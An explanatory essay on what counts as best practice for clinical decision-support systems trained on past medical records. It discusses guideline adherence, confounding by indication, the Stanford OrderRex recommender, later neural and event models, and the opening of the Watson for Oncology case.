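# What counts as best practice for clinical decision support trained on past medical records

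## Background: what a system learns from medical records

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care. It may warn that two drugs interact, estimate the risk that a patient will get worse overnight, or suggest which tests to order next. It usually draws on the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, orders, treatments and notes. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, while others, called learned systems, are trained on data, typically the records of past patients.

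*How artificial intelligence can help us 'Choose Wisely'* (Mehta, Born and Fine, 2021), an article about unnecessary tests and treatments, gives an example of a written rule. If a physician orders an MRI scan of the lower spine without ticking a box for trauma, malignancy or radiculopathy (pain from a compressed nerve root), the software suggests not ordering the scan. The rule also serves as a specification. Three boxes allow eight combinations, so a tester can enter all eight and confirm that the software advises against the scan only when no box is ticked. This test shows whether the software follows the rule, but not whether the rule is good medicine. Mehta and colleagues object that such rules take too little account of the individual patient, and they note that decision support has typically changed physicians' behaviour only a little.

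Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of 50,000 people with back pain. The developer has to choose a label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. If the label is "the doctor ordered an MRI", the model estimates how likely a doctor was to order one for a patient like this. A test on records held back from training can show whether the estimates are accurate. However, the model contains no rule about who should have an MRI that a tester could check.

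A different label changes what the system learns but does not determine what clinicians should do. Mehta and colleagues describe a model for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) whose developers took the label from CT scan results. Such a model estimates how likely a patient is to have a clot, but somebody must still decide how small a risk makes the scan unnecessary. Labels can also be wrong. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* that a diagnostic code for pneumonia may mean only that a clinician screened the patient for it.

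### The candidates for a reference standard

A reference standard is whatever one uses to judge a recommendation. "Best practice", the care clinicians ought to give, is therefore not fully defined until someone names the standard. Several standards could be used for a system trained on medical records, and the same recommendation can be right under one and wrong under another.

Documented care, meaning what the record shows clinicians did for a patient, is the easiest label to obtain because it comes with the training data. OrderRex, a system that recommends what clinicians usually order, starts from it. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that clinicians' actions are tempting labels that "may not be correct". Scoring a model against documented care measures how well it predicts what a clinician would have done, which may not be the best treatment for the patient.

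Expert judgement replaces the record with the opinion of specialists. This can correct common errors, but the result depends a good deal on which specialists are chosen and how many of them answer.

Clinical practice guidelines are recommendations that a professional or public body issues for a defined clinical situation. They look like the written rule for the MRI scan, and researchers have tried to use them that way. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* (Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies that put guidelines or local care pathways into computable form or measured adherence to them. The most common way to measure adherence was to rewrite each recommendation as an event, a condition and an action, then apply the resulting rule to patient records. One team did this for nutrition, with conditions such as day of life, birth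 weight and current state of health.

Many guideline recommendations are lost when guidelines are turned into measures of care. For *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024) extracted 5,609 recommendations from 139 guidelines to measure care in nursing homes. They first dropped 2,136 because the wording was weak ("may", "could"), staff were unlikely to document the action, the text named no action, or the recommendation concerned the institution rather than the resident. After they merged similar recommendations and a panel of experts reviewed the drafts, 236 indicators remained.

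Patient outcomes are a different kind of standard because they show what happened to the patient afterwards. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI relies too heavily on opinions and guidelines as ground truth and should be trained and tested on the actual outcomes of treated patients. They think its long-term goal should be to help write guidelines, not merely to read them. This is difficult because a record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened with a different one.

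The standard of care is a legal measure of the care a clinician owes a patient. Courts derive it from professional custom, from what is reasonable, or from a mix of the two.

### How far practice departs from guidelines

The choice between documented care and guidelines matters because clinicians often don't follow guidelines. Guideline adherence is the share of decisions that match what the applicable guideline recommends. The best-known measurement of it comes from *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003). The researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas, obtained medical records for 6,712 of them, and had nurses check the records against 439 indicators for 30 conditions and preventive care. Participants had received 54.9% of recommended care. The figure was 78.7% for cataract and 10.5% for alcohol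 dependence.

*CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise in Australia with 522 indicators for 22 conditions and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters. Alcohol dependence again had the lowest rate, at 13%, and coronary artery disease had the highest, at 90%. Among providers with more than 300 eligible encounters each, the rate of appropriate care ranged from 32% to 86%, so systems trained on records from different practices could learn quite different patterns of care.

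Later surveys from the same Australian line of research have moved the number very little. Macquarie University's *CareTrack Kids* gives 59.8% for 17 common conditions in children. Hibbert and colleagues, who reviewed the care of 294 nursing-home residents in 2021, put adherence at 53.2%. Studies with a narrower scope scatter more widely:

- *Anaesthesiologists’ guideline adherence in pre-operative evaluation* reports 47% across 9,743 recommendations that software had issued.
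- *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* reports 72.1% for patients of the US public insurer Medicare in 2001–2008.
- *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, a study of Austrian general practice, found adherence lacking in only 16.8% of the indicators it analysed.

A figure of 55 to 60% is a fair summary of the broad surveys, but it depends on which recommendations the researchers count.

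Measured compliance with guidelines also depends on expert judgement and documentation. Every indicator in the American survey needed a median validity score of at least 7 out of 9 from a nine-member panel, so the guideline standard already included expert judgement. In Australia, Runciman and colleagues sent their draft indicators to 319 experts, of whom 45 replied. Their surveyors counted care as not given when the record held no evidence of it. Runciman and colleagues cite an estimate that missing documentation inflates non-compliance by no more than 10%, which would still leave most of the gap between guidelines and care.

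A learned system's recommendations may match guidelines more or less often than the 55% adherence in the records. If the system always recommends what most clinicians do, it will recommend the guideline action for every patient where 60% of clinicians follow the guideline, and for no patient where 40% do. This removes variation between clinicians, which improves care where most of them are right and worsens it where most are wrong. The figures above suggest that care for alcohol dependence would be a poor use for such a system.

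### How strong the guidelines are

A system trained towards guidelines instead of documented care would be limited by the evidence behind those guidelines. Even in cardiology, which has many large trials, that evidence is thinner than an outsider might expect. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) examined 51 current guideline documents from the American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and from Europe. According to ECRI's 2019 summary for health-system managers, multiple randomised trials supported fewer than 10% of the American recommendations. A 2009 review had found 11% at the highest level of evidence, according to NEJM Journal Watch, so the share had not visibly improved in a decade.

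A recommendation can also be strong without high-quality evidence behind it. In the same American guidelines, 14.2% of the recommendations in the strongest class rested on high-quality evidence, according to EBSCO's *Expert opinion and low-quality evidence still drive many strong recommendations in cardiology*. The blood cholesterol guideline had the highest share, at 35%.

Gastroenterology looks similar. *Scientific evidence underlying the American College of Gastroenterology's clinical practice guidelines* found that more than half of the recommendations rested on low-quality evidence or expert opinion, and that 13 of 39 guidelines contained no recommendation with high-level support. The paper also notes that a randomised trial may be impossible for some questions. A recommendation without a trial behind it may well be right, but given these figures, we can't treat every mismatch with a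 guideline as a proven error, whether a clinician or a system produced it.

### Why clinicians depart from guidelines

Some departures from guidelines do not benefit the patient. A clinician may not know the guideline, may prescribe from habit, or may work where the recommended therapy is unavailable. A practice can also take decades to get from the research literature to the bedside, as Mehta and colleagues note. Other departures are good care. The patient may have a second illness that makes the recommended drug dangerous, may have refused it, or may stand to gain from evidence newer than the guideline.

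Studies of actual decisions find both good and bad reasons for departing from guidelines. *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations*, a study of patients with gastrointestinal cancer, lists causes that include comorbidity (other illnesses), the patient's request, enrolment in a trial, the availability of treatment and an out-of-date guideline. Another cause is a physician's differing recommendation, which could reflect either stubbornness or insight. In *Ways to improve guideline adherence in the emergency department*, an interview study about head injuries, nine clinicians had disregarded a guideline on a superior's advice. Ten said they would not apply a guideline if they believed it would not benefit the patient. Some pointed out that guidelines may contradict each other when a patient has several ailments.

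Medical records also include decisions made under guidelines that have since changed. *Nonadherence to changing guidelines in early breast cancer over two decades* tracked drug treatment after surgery. Between 1992–96 and 2007–11, the share of patients for whom the guideline indicated such treatment rose from 43.8% to 98.9%, while adherence fell from 82.2% to 70.1%. Withholding the treatment from a given patient could have been correct in 1994 and an omission in 2010. A model trained on pooled records from the two periods learns from both decisions as if the same guideline had applied.

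Departures from guidelines do not reliably show up as worse results. *The adherence paradox* reports that the breast cancer patients whom doctors treated off guideline in 2003–04 benefited most, which the authors had not expected. They suspect that panels of specialists from several disciplines contributed to the result, and they concede that their indicators did not include patients' preferences.

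Medical records seldom give the reason for a departure, which a reader would need to judge whether it was a good one. Hoang and colleagues found that computable measures of adherence rarely included comorbidity, the acuity of the illness or the clinician's rationale, so software can detect a deviation but usually can't determine whether it was warranted. People with the whole chart in front of them also struggle. *Characterising deviation from treat-to-target strategies for early rheumatoid arthritis* divides departures from a treatment protocol into permissible and non-permissible ones, and acknowledges that its assessment of the reasons was subjective. Runciman and colleagues let their nurses exclude encounters where an indicator did not fit the patient, for example because of an allergy or a risk of bleeding. The nurses and their trainer had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.58 on whether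 an indicator applied, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The behaviour policy, and two ways to learn from it

The training data contain a pattern of clinicians' decisions. Researchers call this pattern the behaviour policy and write it as π_b(a | s), the probability that the clinicians took action a when a patient was in state s. The state is everything about the patient that the system receives, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. If clinicians gave a certain drug to 30 of 40 patients in the same state, π_b for that drug in that state is 0.75.

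The estimate is harder to make from real records because few patients share exactly the same state and history. Ghassemi and colleagues cite a study of 250 million patients in which almost a quarter of those with hypertension had a unique sequence of treatments. A model therefore has to pool similar patients, and its designers decide what counts as similar.

A system can use the pattern to imitate clinicians or to optimise an outcome. To imitate clinicians, it estimates π_b and recommends the action with the highest probability in the patient's state. To optimise an outcome, it estimates, for each action, how many patients in that state would die if all of them received it, and recommends the action with the fewest deaths. Imitation needs only a record of what clinicians did, but optimising requires estimating what would have happened if they had acted differently, which the data do not show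 directly.

In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients for the same infection. The guideline recommends drug G for everyone, but the hospital's doctors usually give drug C and tend to reserve G for the sickest patients.

| Severity | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Mortality | π_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | C | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 0.83 |
| Mild | G | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.17 |
| Severe | C | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 0.25 |
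| Severe | G | 300 | 72 | 24.0% | 0.75 |
| All | C | 600 | 55 | 9.2% | 0.60 |
| All | G | 400 | 76 | 19.0% | 0.40 |

A system that imitates past care recommends C for mild patients and G for severe ones, because those are the more common choices for each group. Its advice matches documented care in 800 of the 1,000 cases. A system that recommended G for everyone would match in only 400, so it would look half as good by this measure.

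G has lower mortality than C among both mild and severe patients. C still looks better on crude mortality, at 9.2% against 19.0%, because three quarters of the patients who received G were severely ill, compared with one sixth of those who received C. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment, here severity, also affects the outcome.

The remedy is to compare the drugs in the same mix of patients, which at this hospital is 60% mild and 40% severe cases. If all of them received C, the expected mortality would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15.0%, or 150 deaths per 1,000 patients. If all received G, it would be 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 24% = 12.0%, or 120 deaths per 1,000. The doctors' actual decisions led to 131 deaths per 1,000, and the imitating system's rule would lead to 126. The system improves slightly on the doctors because it doesn't give C to severe patients,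 which a minority of doctors did, but it repeats the majority's mistake of giving C to mild patients.

The calculation assumes that, within each severity group, the patients who received C and those who received G were otherwise alike. The table cannot confirm this. Ghassemi and colleagues write that causal conclusions from observational records need strong assumptions that no statistical test can check, and that gathering more data will not help. *Guideline Concordant Therapy Prolongs Survival in HER2-Positive Breast Cancer Patients* notes that other illnesses, especially heart disease, may be a main cause of departures from the guideline and may also shorten survival. Part of the apparent survival benefit could therefore be due to the better health of the patients who received the recommended therapy.

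Suppose, lastly, that the doctors judged severity at the bedside and never recorded it. The systems then have only the bottom two rows of the table to learn from. The imitating system recommends C to everyone because 60% of patients received it. The system that optimises survival does the same because 9.2% of patients given C died, compared with 19.0% of those given G. This rule leads to 150 expected deaths. The same two rows could have come from a hospital where all the patients were equally ill and G really did kill twice as many. A hundred thousand more records of this kind would not distinguish the two hospitals, but a trial that assigned the drugs at random would, because severity could no longer influence which drug a patient received.

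## OrderRex: recommending what clinicians usually order

When a patient enters hospital, a physician orders blood tests, scans, drugs and consultations through the EHR. Hospitals usually offer order sets, which are checklists that committees write for common situations, such as an admission for pneumonia. Committees can write only so many, and each needs revision when medicine changes. Chen and Altman (2014), in *Automated Physician Order Recommendations and Outcome Predictions by Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records*, saw this manual work as a limit on decision support and proposed using statistics to extract the expertise from past orders instead. This work at Stanford led to OrderRex, which its developers compare to the online shop feature that shows what other buyers of a product also bought.

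OrderRex holds only counts of documented care, and its developers have tested in several ways whether those counts make good advice.

### How the counts become suggestions

*OrderRex* (Chen, Podchiyska and Altman, 2015) used one year of hospital stays, with more than 18,000 patients and more than 5.4 million recorded items, including orders, laboratory results and diagnosis codes. The method treats each patient as a timeline of items and discards the rare ones, which leaves about 1,500 distinct items. This loses little data, because a few items make up most of any hospital record. *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, a later paper by Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, started with 27,000 distinct items and ignored those that occurred fewer than 256 times. This removed almost nine tenths of the items but only 5% of the entries.

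For each pair of items, the program then counts the patients for whom both occurred within a set time of each other, such as 24 hours. The time window matters because two antibiotics ordered within the same hour probably belong to one plan, while two orders placed several days apart may be largely unrelated. When a new patient arrives, the program looks up the items already in the record, such as the admission diagnosis and the first few orders, and ranks all other orders by how strongly they are associated with those items.

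"How strongly" can mean two things. Suppose that a hospital has treated 10,000 patients, 200 of them for suspected meningitis (the figures are invented).

| Order | All patients | Patients with suspected meningitis | Probability given the diagnosis | Ratio to overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 9,000 | 190 | 95% | 1.06 |
| Culture of spinal fluid | 150 | 120 | 60% | 40 |

If n_A is the number of patients with diagnosis A and n_AB the number who had both the diagnosis and order B, the probability of the order is n_AB / n_A. Ranking by probability puts the blood count first, as it would for almost any diagnosis, because nearly everybody in hospital has one. The other ranking divides this probability by the share of all patients who received the order. That puts the culture first, because physicians order it 40 times as often for these patients as for patients in general.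 OrderRex measures the disproportion with related statistics, such as the relative risk or a P-value, which have the same effect. In the version that Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) tested in *OrderRex clinical user testing*, physicians saw ten "Common Orders" ranked by probability and ten "Related Orders" ranked by P-value.

The developers tested the lists on a separate group of patients by comparing the suggestions with what physicians then ordered. According to *OrderRex*, 38% of the top ten suggestions matched an actual order. A list of the hospital's most common orders, identical for every patient, matched 33%, so the personal list gained about half a match per ten suggestions. Ranking by relative risk produced a larger gain, from 4% to 16%, on a measure that gives more credit for finding uncommon orders. This second result is probably more useful, because physicians rarely need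 software to remind them of common orders such as a blood count.

OrderRex also predicted outcomes from the same counts. It predicted death within 30 days with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.84. The AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

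This result is weak evidence that the suggested orders help patients, because orders reflect what the physician already suspects. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* describes models trained on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, such as demographic details and first-day charges. The models reached 0.89 for death in hospital without any measurements of the patient's body. The researchers give the example of troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. An order for troponin predicts a diagnosis of heart attack very well because physicians order the test when they suspect one, so a physician who has just ordered it learns nothing from the prediction.

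### Wisdom of the crowd or tyranny of the mob

Chen and Altman (2015), in *Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records for Clinical Order Recommendations*, put the main doubt about the method into their subtitle, "Wisdom of the Crowd or Tyranny of the Mob?" The optimistic answer is that a group's pooled judgement is often better than that of its average member. There is some evidence for this in prescribing. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers* used survey answers from 787 prescribers to simulate groups of different sizes. Taking the median treatment duration recommended by a group of three or more could bring the answer closer to the guideline.

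However, pooling works only under certain conditions. *Crowd Intelligence for the Classification of Fractures and Beyond* lists diversity of opinion, some knowledge behind each opinion, and independence of one opinion from another. Hospital orders are often not independent, because trainees carry out their seniors' plans and everyone works from the same order sets. If a committee puts two tests on one checklist, physicians will tend to order them together, and a program that counts pairs will find a strong association that the committee created. Unlike 787 answers to a survey of prescribers, 787 identical orders in one hospital may express the opinion of a handful of people. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their data came from a single medical centre, where a few prominent clinicians could have shifted the patterns. Pooling also doesn't correct an error that most of the crowd shares.

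The developers reply in Atlas of Science's lay summary, *OrderRex*, that one should compare the system with the status quo, in which physicians practise from their individual experience. This comparison is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to install the software. It is also an easier test to pass, because the crowd could be better than the typical physician and still wrong about a particular treatment.

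The Stanford researchers used guidelines, a standard from outside the records, to test whether common orders were good orders. They reviewed the clinical literature for six common admission diagnoses, including pneumonia and chest pain, and listed the appropriate orders for each. They then checked whether the recommender ranked those orders above the rest. Lists learned from the hospital's clinicians as a whole scored an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the diagnosis. The hospital's own order sets, written by experts, scored between 0.65 and 0.77.

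This is good evidence against the worst case, in which common practice and recommended practice are largely unrelated. I would not conclude more than that from the gap between the two scores, for two reasons related to the AUROC itself.

An order set is an unranked checklist, so its AUROC can't reflect how it would rank the thousand or so items it leaves out. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a later study from Stanford, left the AUROC of order sets blank for this reason. AUROC can also be high when physicians underuse a recommended test. Chen and colleagues ranked 1,270 candidate orders, most of them irrelevant to any one diagnosis. If a guideline recommends a test for every patient and physicians order it for only 40%, the test will still land near the top of the list. A high AUROC is therefore compatible with the low rates of guideline adherence that surveys find.

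### Choosing whom to learn from

Because a recommender trained on all clinicians may learn from bad ones as well as good ones, the Stanford researchers tried learning only from the good ones, using records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared patients' observed 30-day mortality with the expected rate and used a P-value to express how far the two differed. This gave them a low-mortality group of 397 clinicians (21.8%) and a high-mortality group of 110 (6.0%). They then trained a recommender on each of three sets of patients with similar recorded characteristics: 1,046 seen by low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 seen by high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 seen by clinicians of all kinds.

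Selecting the low-mortality clinicians did not help. Their lists scored 0.79 to 0.84 against the guideline references, below the unselected crowd's 0.86 to 0.91. When the researchers compared the lists with the actual orders for patients who had done better than expected, the crowd scored 0.91, the low-mortality group 0.87 and the order sets 0.78. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A select group may have better habits, but it leaves fewer records to count, which makes the counts noisier. The crowd's set was five times as large, so part of its advantage may come simply from having more patients.

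Mortality is also a crude measure for identifying good clinicians. If a clinician has 50 patients with an expected mortality of 4%, two deaths are expected. Having no deaths is only weak evidence of skill, because an average clinician would have the same record 13% of the time (0.96 to the power of 50). A clinician with 500 such patients and ten deaths, where 20 are expected, has much stronger evidence in their favour, because chance alone would produce a result that good only about 1% of the time. Selecting clinicians by P-value thus favours those with many patients. The selection also depends on the estimate of expected deaths, which can only account for what the record contains. A physician who attracts patients with better support at home, or who hands the sickest ones to a colleague, may seem to save lives.

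Even if the 397 clinicians really were better than their colleagues, their patients' survival would not show which orders made the difference, or whether any did. The clinicians might notice deterioration sooner, or work with better nurses. Death within 30 days is also the wrong outcome to measure for many decisions. For example, the choice of painkiller for a sore hip matters to the patient but will rarely show up in mortality.

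Based on this experiment, a hospital probably loses little by learning from all its clinicians. The experiment does not establish that the orders of low-mortality clinicians are best practice. Those orders matched guidelines less well, perhaps because the sample was smaller. Mortality may also be a bad measure of how well someone orders tests and drugs, or the guideline lists may omit some of what keeps patients alive.

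*Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) compared order patterns from a university service staffed by teams with trainees and a service staffed only by attending physicians, who have finished their training. The two sets of patterns differed somewhat, but their top orders were similar, and both agreed with guideline references. This suggests that trainees' orders do not spoil the data, at least for the most common orders.

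Developers can also train a recommender on clinicians from one field. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* used the records of 3,424 children referred to hormone specialists at Stanford. The recommender learned which tests the specialists ordered first, so that a referring doctor could order them before the visit. Its precision was 48%, against 37% for a list of the most common orders. The specialists plausibly know more than the doctors the recommender advises, whereas a hospital's physicians as a group have no such advantage when the recommender advises those same physicians. The developers also asked specialists whether the suggestions were appropriate, which brings back expert judgement as a second standard.

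### How quickly the records age

Even well-chosen clinicians change their ordering habits over time. Chen and colleagues trained separate recommenders on records from different years and tested each on patients admitted in 2013. Each recommender used data from the first four hours of an admission to predict the orders placed in the next 24 hours.

| Training years | Patients | Precision of top ten | Weighted recall of top ten |
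|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10,727 | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 12,503 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 2009–2012 | 34,812 | 35.4% | 12.2% |

Training on the 2012 records gave much better predictions than training on the 2009 records. Adding records from three earlier years to the 2012 records almost tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse. In a further analysis, the group estimated that the data's relevance has a half-life of about four months. At that rate, a year-old record is an eighth as useful as a new one for predicting what physicians will order.

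Ordering patterns changed more in some areas of medicine than in others. The researchers compared the ranked orders for each diagnosis in 2009 and 2012 using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists) that gives most weight to the top-ranked orders. Chemotherapy, which follows fixed plans, scored 0.67, while pneumonia scored 0.35. The 2009 pneumonia list included the antiviral drug oseltamivir and isolation for respiratory infection because the hospital was dealing with the swine flu pandemic. By 2012 ordinary antibiotics had taken their place. A recommender trained in 2009 would have kept suggesting oseltamivir and isolation after the pandemic ended.

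Joint pain had the lowest score, 0.29. The 2009 list included tests for the cause of arthritis, such as a cell count and culture of the joint fluid. By 2012 an intravenous opioid had moved up the list, along with several laxatives for the constipation that opioids cause. Chen and colleagues note that the change may reflect a different mix of patients or a shift from surgical to medical teams. Whatever the reason, a recommender trained on the 2012 list would predict 2013 orders more accurately than one trained on the 2009 list and would suggest opioids more readily, but its accuracy would not show whether the change had improved care.

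Retraining on recent records keeps such a system up to date with practice, but not necessarily with evidence. When a trial shows that a common treatment is useless, the recommender will keep suggesting it until enough physicians have stopped ordering it. If those physicians use the recommender, its suggestions may slow the change.

### A randomised test on simulated patients

Kumar and colleagues tested how physicians work when they can see the recommender's suggestions, which no physician used in the comparisons above. Between October 2018 and December 2019, 43 physicians each worked through five simulated cases on a copy of their hospital's ordering screen. The cases were a dangerous irregular heartbeat, fever after chemotherapy, bleeding from veins in the gullet, bacterial meningitis and a clot in the lung. The simulated patient improved or deteriorated depending on the orders. Each physician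 had the recommender for three randomly chosen cases, and had ordinary search and order sets for all five.

Four physicians graded every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate), first separately and then in discussion, with guidelines and studies available. The average score per order, the main measure, was 0.11 points lower with the recommender (95% confidence interval from 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher), so the study found no clear effect in either direction. The physicians placing orders used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they had them. With the recommender, they placed a median of 16 orders instead of 15 and needed 49 clicks instead of 56, but did not finish faster. In a survey afterwards, 96% agreed that the system would be useful in their job.

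This eases the fear that physicians would follow common but bad suggestions, but the test had limited power to detect that. The cases were emergencies with well-known treatments, where common practice is likely to be right. No order in the fever case had a negative score, and only one did in the lung clot case, so the recommender had almost nothing harmful to suggest in those cases. The graders had also designed the cases, and one of them, Jonathan Chen, had developed OrderRex. Before they discussed their scores, their agreement was moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

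The extra order may matter more than the unchanged average. Kumar and colleagues warn that one more order per case could add up to a large cost across a health system. A program that learns from past orders has many examples of what physicians ordered but no explicit record of what they decided not to order, so its natural output is a list of more things to order.

The recommender in the study was trained on records up to 2014, at least four years before the sessions. Its data lose relevance quickly, so a current version might have done better. The older records did not noticeably lower the physicians' scores, perhaps because treatment for these five emergencies had changed little.

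### Larger models with the same target

Later systems replaced counting pairs with models that can combine many items at once. *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models* summarised each patient as a mixture of up to 32 recurring themes, such as "critical care" or "pneumonia". Its predictions of the next day's orders had a precision of 24% and a recall of 47%, compared with 16% and 35% for order sets.

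Wang and colleagues developed ClinicNet, a neural network from 2020, with the records of 57,624 Stanford patients. For each moment in a patient's stay, it uses 19,661 features describing what happened in the previous day, week, month and longer to estimate the probability of each of 1,639 orders in the next 24 hours. They trained it on entries from before 2011 and tested it on entries from after 2011. At the same recall of about 47%, 32% of ClinicNet's suggestions matched an actual order, compared with 15% of the items in the order set the physician had opened.

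The comparison counts a test in an order set as the committee's mistake each time a physician skips it, even if the committee included the test because a guideline recommends it. Wang and colleagues suggest that low precision points to superfluous items. That may often be true, but precision would be just as low if physicians were neglecting good advice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that physicians make mistakes and that their decisions are "not a true gold standard". Having experts check the decisions was largely infeasible with so many records.

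ClinicNet also predicts which of the hospital's 610 existing order sets the physician will want and offers that one. This partly avoids the problem, because the content comes from a committee and the records are used only to select the order set. It extends the reach of the committee's work, although the choice of order set still follows past habit.

The largest models of this type predict more than orders. Epic, the company whose record software many American hospitals use, runs a pooled database called Cosmos. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used it to train the Comet models, described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. A medical event can be a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passage of time. Comet works much like a language model, with events in place of words. It reads a patient's history,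 generates a likely next event, adds that to the history and repeats. To estimate a risk, it simulates many futures for the patient and counts how many contain the event of interest. If 6 of 100 simulated futures include a stroke within three years, the estimated risk is 6%.

Waxler and colleagues tested the Comet models on 78 tasks. The models generally matched or beat those built for a single task, and larger versions did better. Among the exceptions were patients being treated for high cholesterol, for whom the specialised models were better at predicting every diagnosis tested. The researchers could not explain why. Comet is a large advance on OrderRex as a forecasting tool, since a single model covers hundreds of thousands of possible events.

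Its training objective, though, is still to reproduce the record. The model learns the probability of a whole history x_1, …, x_T as a product of steps:

P(x_1, …, x_T) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

When the next event is an order, the corresponding factor is the behaviour policy, with the patient's entire history as the state. When it is a laboratory result, the factor combines the patient's biology with a clinician's decision to run the test. A perfect model of this kind would order a useless scan exactly as often as clinicians do. Such models are also tested on how closely they reproduce actual care. Waxler and colleagues generated 25 simulated years for each of 20,000 patients and checked that diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures were as frequent as in the patients' real futures. Real patients miss much of the care that guidelines recommend, so a model that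 gave simulated patients all of it would fail this check.

Such a model may favour the worse of two drugs if someone uses it to choose a treatment by adding each drug to the patient's history in a separate set of simulations and comparing the results. This can happen even when the forecasts are accurate for patients whose doctors chose each drug, because of confounding by indication, as with drugs C and G in the background section. A real record contains many signs of how ill the patient was, such as earlier results and admissions, so forecasts based on the whole record may be less distorted than a simple table. Training does not guarantee that the distortion is gone, and a better score at predicting the next event does not measure it.

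Comet's training data run from January 2012 to April 2025, so they mix decisions made as practice changed. A larger model may be less affected by this than OrderRex was, if it can infer from the record roughly when the treatment took place. Even then, it would reproduce the usual practice of that period, whether or not the evidence supported that practice.

### Using records only where guidelines are silent

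A more modest proposal is to follow the guideline and use past records only where it gives no answer. Toussi, Lamy and colleagues (2009), in *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions*, tried this with the French guideline for type 2 diabetes. They rewrote the guideline as conditions and actions, listed all 192 combinations of the patient characteristics it used, and merged these into 16 patient profiles. The guideline had no rule for some profiles and an incomplete one for others, such as an instruction to prescribe two drugs without naming them.

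The researchers then sorted 463 patient records from 2003 and 2004, from a hospital near Paris, into the profiles. For the profiles with gaps, a program searched for the characteristics that best separated patients who received different treatments. It produced 27 rules, which the researchers could attach to the guideline's decision tree. One rule covered patients whose blood sugar was still poorly controlled on three oral drugs, a situation the guideline did not mention. The hospital's physicians moved these patients to insulin if their morning blood sugar was above 230 mg/dl and otherwise continued the three drugs.

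Clinicians can easily read and reject such rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the rules often rest on little data. One rule on when to give insulin applied to only two patients. Several others amount to continuing the current type of treatment, and the data don't show whether clinicians chose to continue it after careful thought or failed to reconsider it. Toussi and colleagues accept that the rules are only as good as the prescriptions behind them. They recommend the method where scientific evidence is lacking and the records come from leading experts whose practice can count as standard or optimal, so someone must decide who the experts are, as with OrderRex.

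The study also shows how hard it is to tell whether a departure from the guideline is promising or just a bad habit. According to the guideline in force, a third oral drug had no benefit for patients whose blood sugar remained high on two. The hospital's physicians prescribed one anyway, and the revised guideline of 2006 accepted the practice. Toussi and colleagues conclude that the physicians were in some ways ahead of the guideline. They also ran their program on the whole database, without restricting it to the gaps. Physicians changed treatment when HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, reached 8.4%, 9.6% and 10.3%, while the guidelines' thresholds were 6%, 6.5% and 8%. A system trained on all the records in 2004 would have learned both the third drug and the late changes of treatment, and nothing in the data would have shown that the next guideline would adopt only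 the first.

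## Watson for Oncology: one hospital's experts as the standard

The French diabetes researchers left open which experts a system should learn from. IBM chose those at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, under a 2012 deal to train a system that would recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. According to IBM, by 2018 the product, Watson for Oncology, covered 13 cancers and was used by 230 hospitals around the world. Advisory Board (2021), a health-care research firm, reported that IBM had discontinued it. The case is still instructive because the developers started with medical records and then largely replaced them with the judgement of a few specialists.

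### From patient records to constructed cases

The original plan relied on patient records. eWEEK's *IBM Watson to Aid Sloan-Kettering With Cancer Research* described a system that would include a database of the hospital's de-identified patient data. A few years into the project, the trade magazine MM&M reported that a team had spent about 15,000 hours loading thousands of patient cases, nearly 500 journals and textbooks, and 12 million pages of medical literature.

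*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) includes a different account of the training, which the hospital gave later. In 2014 the developers were still using historical cases, but IBM then decided that "synthetic" cases would work better. These were invented patients, designed to represent groups of real ones, and the hospital's doctors supplied the treatment for each. The hospital gave two reasons for the change: treatment was changing so fast that old cases did not necessarily reflect current standards, and a record shows only the treatment one patient received, while a synthetic case can list several good options.

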